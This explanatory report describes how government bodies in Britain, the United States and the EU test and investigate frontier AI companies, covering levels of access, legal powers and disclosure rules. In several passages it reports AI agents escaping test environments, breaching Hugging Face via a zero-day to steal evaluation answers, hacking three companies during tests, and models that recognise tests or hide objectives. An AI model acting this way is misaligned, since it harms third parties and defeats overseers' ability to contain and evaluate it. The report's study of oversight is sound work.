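# Government bodies that evaluate AI companies: their design, their powers of access and the rules on disclosing what they find

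## What a government AI evaluator does and what powers it can hold

A government AI evaluator is a public office that tests artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, or investigates the conduct of the companies that build them. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2026, the Associated Press reported a new name for it, abbreviated CAISSI. In the European Union, this work is done by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

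Government AI evaluators focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines them by performance, counting a system as frontier as long as it is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

Government AI evaluators differ a good deal beyond their shared subject. How much an evaluator can find out depends on its job, how far its staff can see into the model and the company, and the law behind its requests. Separate rules govern what happens to its findings.

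### Testing, auditing and investigating

For these offices, evaluation mainly means testing a model. Staff give it tasks and measure, for example, whether it can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether its safeguards hold against a user determined to get round them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines evaluation slightly more broadly, to include a system's "potential impacts" as well as its capabilities and vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found safety problems through such testing before release, and that the developers then dealt with them.

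An audit examines the company. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they watch for and the protections they will apply once a model has them. An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, including whether it ran the tests it promised, who approved the release and whether the protections were working on the day of release. Querying the model cannot answer these questions. Harm can also come from a model that never reaches customers, for instance through theft or use inside the company, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation.

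Developers had invited little outside scrutiny of this kind by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their published frameworks. OpenAI scored 50% on external audit, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%. Even OpenAI's framework, which required third parties to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, did not commit the company to an outside check on whether it follows the framework.

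An investigator starts after something has gone wrong and tries to establish what the system did, who knew, and when. The evidence is mostly a record of the past, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by how much of that record they can get. The model's owner has the model, its training data and the process that produced it. A business that runs somebody else's model has the logs, the instructions in force at the time, and a trace of each tool the system used. An outside regulator who arrives after the event typically begins with inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and needs the company's cooperation for anything more.

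An outside investigation of an AI company can be narrow. In a recent case, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the incident, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Investigators on those terms can confirm or correct a company's account of the points it agreed to discuss, but they are badly placed to discover what it left out.

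According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, Britain's 2026 Budget gave AISI an extra £120m and put £40m into a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Separating investigation from testing may make sense. A company benefits from a test because it can fix what the testers find, but an investigation may end in blame, so companies might be less open with testers whose office also investigated incidents.

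### Levels of access

Access means what a company lets an outsider use or see. The usual terms for it come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applied them to AI audits. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view. Outside-the-box access covers material other than the model itself, such as source code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

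Anyone can query the public product, and an office with no other access can still learn how a model behaves for ordinary customers and whether known tricks get past its safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because queries yield concrete evidence about the specific system and the same procedure works on every model. It also treats the results as guaranteed to match the model's behaviour in practice, a claim that has held up poorly. Goyal and colleagues point to models that can recognise a test, and to developers who could manipulate the evidence they hand over. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that guardrails on the public product can hide what the model is capable of, and that testing a released product comes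 too late to inform the release.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards shows whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or has it but is blocked from using it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts and answers. If the public product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may lack the skill, or it may be highly skilled and behind a good filter. The difference matters a great deal if somebody later finds a way past the filter. Evaluators can find out which is true by turning off the classifiers and testing a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, since the tester sees nothing of the model's internals.

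Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the tester chooses, is used to bring out abilities that prompting misses. It gives a more reliable upper bound on what someone able to retrain the model could do with it. A tester who has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also observe the model's internal signals as it runs, which offers some hope of detecting whether it is concealing something. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

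Goyal and colleagues tested how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how unequally a simple classifier treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. In detecting lies told by four large language models, most of the gain came from the first step into the hidden layers, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. None of these tasks measures a dangerous ability, and two of the three used small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about tests for abilities such as skill in cyberattacks. They do cast doubt on the assumption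 that deeper access is always what an evaluator should bargain for.

Companies have reason to object to giving this much access, because even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can let an outsider work out its size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. A partial remedy is to let testers run whatever analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

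An evaluator can learn what a company knew and did from its internal documents, logs and staff, but not from any version of the model. Companies can disclose a little of this material or a lot. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is close to the least a company could disclose. Full internal reports and transcripts would let an evaluator judge whether a low score reflected the limits of the model or a half-hearted test. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and interviews with staff. Audits and investigations can hardly proceed without this material. This kind of access does not require the earlier levels, since a regulator may hold thousands of a company's emails without ever having run its model.

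Time limits what evaluators can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues estimate that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

### Legal tools, from weakest to strongest

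The ranking here follows how much control the company keeps over what the office learns.

1. Under an agreement the company consents to access and can stop consenting. AISI works this way. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and the company disagree about safety. Third parties can interfere too. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review.

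2. A duty to file reports binds the company whether or not it consents, and nobody has to ask. Much then hangs on the definition of a reportable event. California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, covers "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrow: death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not qualify. Such duties are still uncommon in any dependable form. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

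3. With a request for information, a formal written demand from a regulator, the office chooses the question. The European Commission sends these under Article 91 of the AI Act, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The company still searches its own files and writes its own answer.

4. A subpoena is an order to produce documents or testimony, and a court can enforce it. It reaches original records and named individuals, who may have to answer under oath. American agencies also use a close relative, the civil investigative demand, before they bring a lawsuit.

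5. An inspection, or an order to run a test, frees the office from having to know which document to ask for. Its staff go and look, or they specify the test and receive the result. Britain may acquire something like this. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critic of the clause, reads it broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require them to test their models. The bill was still to come into force at the start of December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* appeared.

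6. An order restricting a model can delay its release, suspend it or take it off the market. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Revera's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, puts the penalties at up to 3% of global annual turnover and, at the extreme, withdrawal of the model. British MPs want comparable powers for a new regulator separate from AISI, which could also pause high-risk training, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains.

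An order of that last kind produces no information. Its use to an evaluator lies in the weight it lends to every milder request.

Strong legal powers and deep access to models do not reliably go together. AISI has tested models before their release without any power to compel companies. An agency with subpoena power but no engineers could collect documents for a year and still be unsure what a model can do.

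### Where a finding goes next

Suppose an evaluator, during a routine test, reads a log showing that the company's staff knew a safeguard had failed a week before release. Rules about confidentiality, use and referral determine what happens to the log.

Confidentiality rules determine who may see the log. Some secrecy seems justified, since the log may contain trade secrets or a description of the failure that an attacker could use. For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. It matters who prepares the public version, and in the Hugging Face inquiry OpenAI did.

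A use restriction limits what people who see a company's log may do with it. The rule might be that information a company gives for safety testing cannot support a fine or a prosecution. Secrecy is a separate matter, because a log kept from the public can still be used to fine the company, and one printed in a newspaper can still be barred from court. The argument for a use restriction is that companies will show more to an office that cannot use the material against them. How much the restriction covers depends on its wording, especially whether it applies only to the log or also to evidence a prosecutor finds by using the log. Immunity is different from both, in that it protects a person from prosecution in return for evidence they were compelled to give.

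In a referral, an evaluator or regulator passes a case or evidence to a prosecutor. The law may forbid, permit or require this. If the law only permits it, the company has to guess how the evaluator will use that discretion, and may be guarded as a result. A duty to refer achieves little if a confidentiality clause stops the evaluator from handing over the evidence, and a referral is much less useful if a use restriction keeps the evidence out of court.

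### Four offices by job and strongest tool

| Office | Job | Strongest tool |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Tests models, often before release | Agreement |
| CAISI (United States) | Tests models, often before release | Agreement |
| AI Office (European Union) | Checks companies against the AI Act; can also test models | Order restricting a model, including withdrawal from the market |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Receives incident reports under SB 53 | Duty to file reports |

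## Testing by agreement: the British and American institutes

Supporters of testing by agreement hold that a government learns most about frontier models when it acts as a trusted technical partner with no power to punish. AISI and CAISI both work on that principle, though the US government has been blunter about it. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute in June 2025, he called the change a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

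The main attraction of testing by agreement is early access. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, complains that existing law applies to AI mainly after deployment. A regulator enforcing that law therefore usually acts after release, whereas a tester with an agreement can have the model weeks before customers do. A new law could also provide early access.

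These agreements are also quick to write and revise. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the current American agreements with "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Legislatures are slower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected a basic regulatory framework to follow his 2023 testimony to Congress. Three years later there was still none, and a government that had waited for one would have done no testing in that time. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman attributes the framework's absence partly to the speed at which the technology changes.

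Another argument for testing by agreement is that companies are more likely to be candid with testers who help them fix faults than with officials who assign blame. This argument would matter most if it were true, but it has the least support. The best evidence for it is NIST's remark that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which no law obliges them to do. This shows that companies will share sensitive things with a tester that cannot punish them, but not that they would share less with one that could.

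### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, calls it the first body of its kind in the world. Its job is to build a scientific understanding of what the most advanced systems can do, work with developers on security and alignment before release, and give ministers independent evidence.

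AISI is part of a government department, the Cabinet Office, and has no statutory powers. The Cabinet Office took it over in July 2026, under its *Machinery of Government changes*, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Britain's AI testers therefore work in the same department as the officials responsible for spreading the use of AI in government.

When the government renamed AISI in 2025, it also shifted the institute's focus towards weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and away from questions such as bias. AISI still studies whether models do what their operators intend.

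AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that the institute has "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" and talks to the industry daily, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under those arrangements before its release, but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave to no organisation outside the United States.

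The finding that ministers cite most prominently came in May 2026, when AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a fivefold increase in a year, and Narayan adds that the most recent models have substantially exceeded the trend. Length is a sensible measure because it can keep rising as long as testers can write longer tasks, while scores on a fixed test flatten out once models approach full marks. The result also covers the whole field, so a single developer testing only its own models could not easily have produced it.

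The figure is a weaker guide to what an attacker could do with these models. Completing a task in a test falls some way short of breaking into a defended organisation, and the trend line does not measure that gap. A government can use the figure to see how quickly its assumptions go out of date, which may be more useful to a ministry deciding what to defend first.

AISI has also published research on what it calls cheating, when a model pursues something outside its task or breaks the task's explicit rules. *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's account, reports concern that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, particularly in cybersecurity. Cheating also complicates the testing itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) lists AISI among the arrangements with the widest gap in ability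 between overseer and system, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models that recognise a test. If that is right, a statute guaranteeing AISI such access would not solve it either, and the shortage is of people who can design tests that models do not recognise.

Testing of this kind carries its own risks. In 2026, an AISI agent working on a test task with little or no supervision took consequential actions that its operators had not intended. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. It stopped all the relevant activity, investigated and published the results, and it is now tightening internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time and strengthening the enclosed environments in which agents run. A developer that lends the government an unreleased model is trusting it to contain the model, and a legal right of access would not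 resolve that concern either.

### Britain's argument over legislation

AISI's incident was one of several that summer, including others at OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan responded on 7 September but did not announce an AI bill. Ministers would instead consider whether to clarify or strengthen protections for autonomous systems through existing cyber-security rules, a forthcoming statutory code or technical guidance, with AISI supplying evidence. The minister argued that known security measures and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

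That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a single regulator, pointing out that existing regulators cannot test a system before release or block it. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that the regulator would set codes of practice and impose sanctions. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance, since private members' bills rarely become law and this one had no government backing.

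The more detailed challenge to testing by agreement came from the Commons business committee. It opened an inquiry on 13 October by hearing employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI appeared on the final panel with senior officials. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence also showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

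The committee's report of 18 November called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers, answerable to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. The MPs praised what voluntary cooperation had achieved, and they proposed keeping AISI out of enforcement to protect it.

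The separation may be hard to maintain. A new regulator would need to know what models can do, and AISI already has the people who can find out. If AISI passes its results on, companies will soon treat a conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator. If it doesn't, the regulator must recruit a second set of experts from a very small pool or rely on what the companies choose to file. MPs could reasonably reply that some loss of candour is worth accepting for the power to stop a dangerous release. The two sides differ mainly on how much candour would be lost, which nobody has measured.

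Britain has the further difficulty that American and Chinese firms outside its jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Supporters of agreements can fairly say that a British statute would have trouble reaching a laboratory in San Francisco. But the firms' location also weakens the case for agreements, which depend on the goodwill of a foreign company and sometimes of its government.

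### CAISI and its agreements

The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, under a 2023 executive order. It announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. After the change of president it was expected to turn from safety to acceleration, but it went on testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core work, evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, had stayed much the same. Some lawmakers had drafted legislation to give the institute permanent legal standing, but none had passed, so its existence still depended on the administration.

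CAISI renegotiated the terms of the 2024 partnerships to reflect directives from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships continue under "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, which usually record what each side intends without binding it as a contract would. NIST has not explained what changed.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the total to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta.

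The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join in, and the TRAINS Taskforce collects their feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which presumably lets experts compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons or hacking tools, a check that few private testers could make.

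By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. This is a respectable total for an office with no legal powers, and it is the strongest evidence in favour of agreements. It is hard to interpret, however, because NIST gave no breakdown by company or stage, and a brief check counts the same as a month of work. NIST's announcement contains no minimum period of access and no duty to delay a release if a test goes badly. The stated aim is to drive "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the decision with the developer.

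CAISI needed no agreement for its best-known public evaluation, because DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models it tested, publishes its weights. In 2025 CAISI ran DeepSeek's models and several American models through the same tests and found the Chinese ones behind on performance, cost and security. An American agency that finds American products better invites some suspicion, particularly when NIST lists an understanding of "international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements. Other researchers can repeat the tests on an openly released model, but not on an unreleased model from OpenAI, where the public has to rely on what the government or the company reports.

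### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft out of concern about stifling innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed version gives it 30. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and the final text brings the commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI, into the consultations.

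Section 3 sets out the scheme for frontier models. As a first step, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

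The order's only criterion for the label is cyber ability. Under its text, a model that gave exceptional help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's existing agreements also cover biological and chemical risks, so the order adds a second, narrower channel.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together. That release can come well before a public launch, so the government may see a model earlier than readers would expect from press reports, which often shorten the period to 30 days before release. The purpose is to let defenders of critical infrastructure find and patch weaknesses before attackers have a similar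 tool.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not specify whether the requirement on use would keep test results out of enforcement cases. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need some other legal ground to sue.

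Finally, section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3, and would not stop Congress, or a later president with a new order, from requiring a licence.

### The framework that followed

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. On 4 August the White House briefed invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that only companies in the process would receive the details. Observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies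 the benchmarking and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly through unnamed people interviewed for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would hold models in high-security environments, limit which employees could access them and keep detailed access logs. Officials from across the administration would conduct the review, with no single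 agency in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they planned to release.

The advantage of testing a near-final model is that customers will use that model. By that stage, though, the company has probably set a launch date, so a serious finding is harder to act on. Late testing may therefore produce more accurate findings but lead to fewer changes.

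Leaving out open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can reliably recall them, so the weeks before release are the last chance to find a dangerous ability and act on it. Supporters could answer that foreign developers of open models would be unlikely to volunteer for review by an American intelligence agency, and that CAISI can test such models after release, as it did with DeepSeek's. Those tests can measure what a model can do, but by then the developer can no longer withhold it.

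OpenAI submitted Astra for review, the first model it had classed as having a critical level of cyber capability. Altman called the review productive and, when discussing whether OpenAI had to take part, said, "But we of course did it."

That "of course" can be read as goodwill or as prudence. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, expects voluntary schemes with wide participation to become standards that everyone must meet in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine says officials could use the review period to extract concessions. These forecasts date from the weeks after the order and come from firms whose business is advising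 worried clients. Still, the point about contracts seems sound. A government that buys AI on a large scale can penalize companies that refuse, even without a statute, and to that extent the American version departs from the ideal of a partner with no power to punish.

By December 2026 the administration was using agreements to supervise companies as well as to test models. Under a separate voluntary accord, representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials on 3 December and accepted a series of deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that January date the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board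 committee review compliance.

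## Access and testing required by law: the European Union, China and bills in the US Congress

An evaluator that works by agreement cannot compel a company to give it access. Supporters of compulsory access therefore want a public authority to be able to demand a frontier model and its related records, and to penalise companies that refuse. They can cite the case of Anthropic's Mythos. According to The Next Web, the European Union sought access to Mythos for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, and Britain did not get the later Mythos 5.1 at all. Neither had the legal power to demand access at the time. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised that this would change for the EU in August 2026, when "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", as Agence Europe reported.

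A company that volunteers for testing also has a large say in which version the testers see, when they see it and for how long. A legal demand gives those choices to the authority, at least formally. It also spreads the burden of testing across companies. A company that lends its model to testers risks delays and leaks, and under a voluntary scheme a rival can avoid those risks by staying out, as Meta was doing with CAISI in May 2026.

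In the United States the argument is mostly about national security. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, contends that voluntary testing cannot replace government review and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do that review, according to MeriTalk. Clearances matter much more for classified tests of the weapons information a model can provide than for tests of whether its safeguards work.

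The European Union's powers to compel AI companies leave room for cooperation. The AI Office calls informal talks with developers, known as technical compliance dialogues, its "first tool of choice", and the European Commission told companies that one important thing would not change in August. The formal powers are for cases where the talks fall short.

### The AI Act's powers, step by step

The AI Act entered into force in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. All these developers must document their models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, must also address dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.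 As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed that a model belonged to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

A company may release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval. The powers below let the Commission check, after release or sometimes before it, whether the company has complied with the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change the sequence of the Commission's powers over models.

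The process can begin with an alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, must also vote for it. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert and can use its other powers without one.

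**Requests for information.** Under Article 91 the Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess whether a company complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for the answer. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if it needs information for its own work.

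The amended Act now lets the AI Office interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, this power comes from Article 75a and covers systems within the Office's exclusive competence, including those built by the same company as the underlying model. ChatGPT seems to fit that description. Article 91 does not provide for interviewing engineers or searching offices, so if the Office wanted to question staff about a model, it might do better to open an investigation into the product.

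**Evaluations.** Under Article 92, the AI Office may test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so to check compliance if the answers to a request for information were insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel, without requesting information first.

The Act lets the Commission request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not go into more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, access may cover the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and evaluators may be allowed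 to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Access may extend to every level that the company's own employees have, which covers the whole range from black-box to white-box testing.

The implementing regulation also addresses ways a company might formally comply while obstructing an evaluation. The Commission can specify minimum performance and speed, so that a slow connection does not defeat the test, and the company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record the testers' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. This seems sensible, since a company that could read the testers' questions could prepare for them next time.

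Access to model weights is the most likely source of dispute. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, so a company that refused to provide them could argue that the Commission had exceeded its mandate by adding them in an implementing rule. The Commission could reasonably reply that the article also refers to further technical means of access. No court has ruled on the question.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, either directly from the panel or through an open call. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any AI provider, including rivals of the company under test. The rule does not ban such ties outright, which may be the only workable standard because developers employ or hire so many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.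 The company under test can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

Under Article 93 the Commission may request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a mitigation measure only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is odd because withdrawal is harsher. Withdrawal must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would presumably expect strong evidence. A company can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and close the matter, so some cases will probably end in something close to an agreement, enforceable by a fine.

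In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it has opened proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must have made an initial finding that the company has broken the Act.

Article 94 gives companies procedural rights borrowed from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The commentary *Article 94* explains that companies must be told about procedures that affect them, have a chance to put their case, and be able to challenge decisions. Under the implementing regulation, if a case may end in a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes.

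The company may then see the Commission's file. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Complete copies go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to the company. These limits matter because some of the evidence may come from a rival or a customer, and businesses that build on a model have a right to complain about its developer.

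**Fines.** Under Article 101 the Commission may fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Refusing information, blocking an evaluation and ignoring a requested measure are each grounds for a fine, whether or not the model is dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that such obstruction is "finable on its own". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every breach it covers. Lawfare puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent.

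The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts this period, up to ten years in all. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

### The break-ins and the first requests

The powers took effect days after two incidents that could have been used to justify them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had carried out the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web, the models reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix yet, and broke in to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, had at first assumed from the sophistication of the attack that a leading AI laboratory was behind it.

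On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep the models away from real systems. Officials said the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission privately before they went public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information from both companies and left open whether to "follow up more formally".

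The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. There were two sets, which press reports tended to treat as one. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The second, about copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) linked all the requests to the summer's incidents, though most of them seem to have had little to do with runaway agents.

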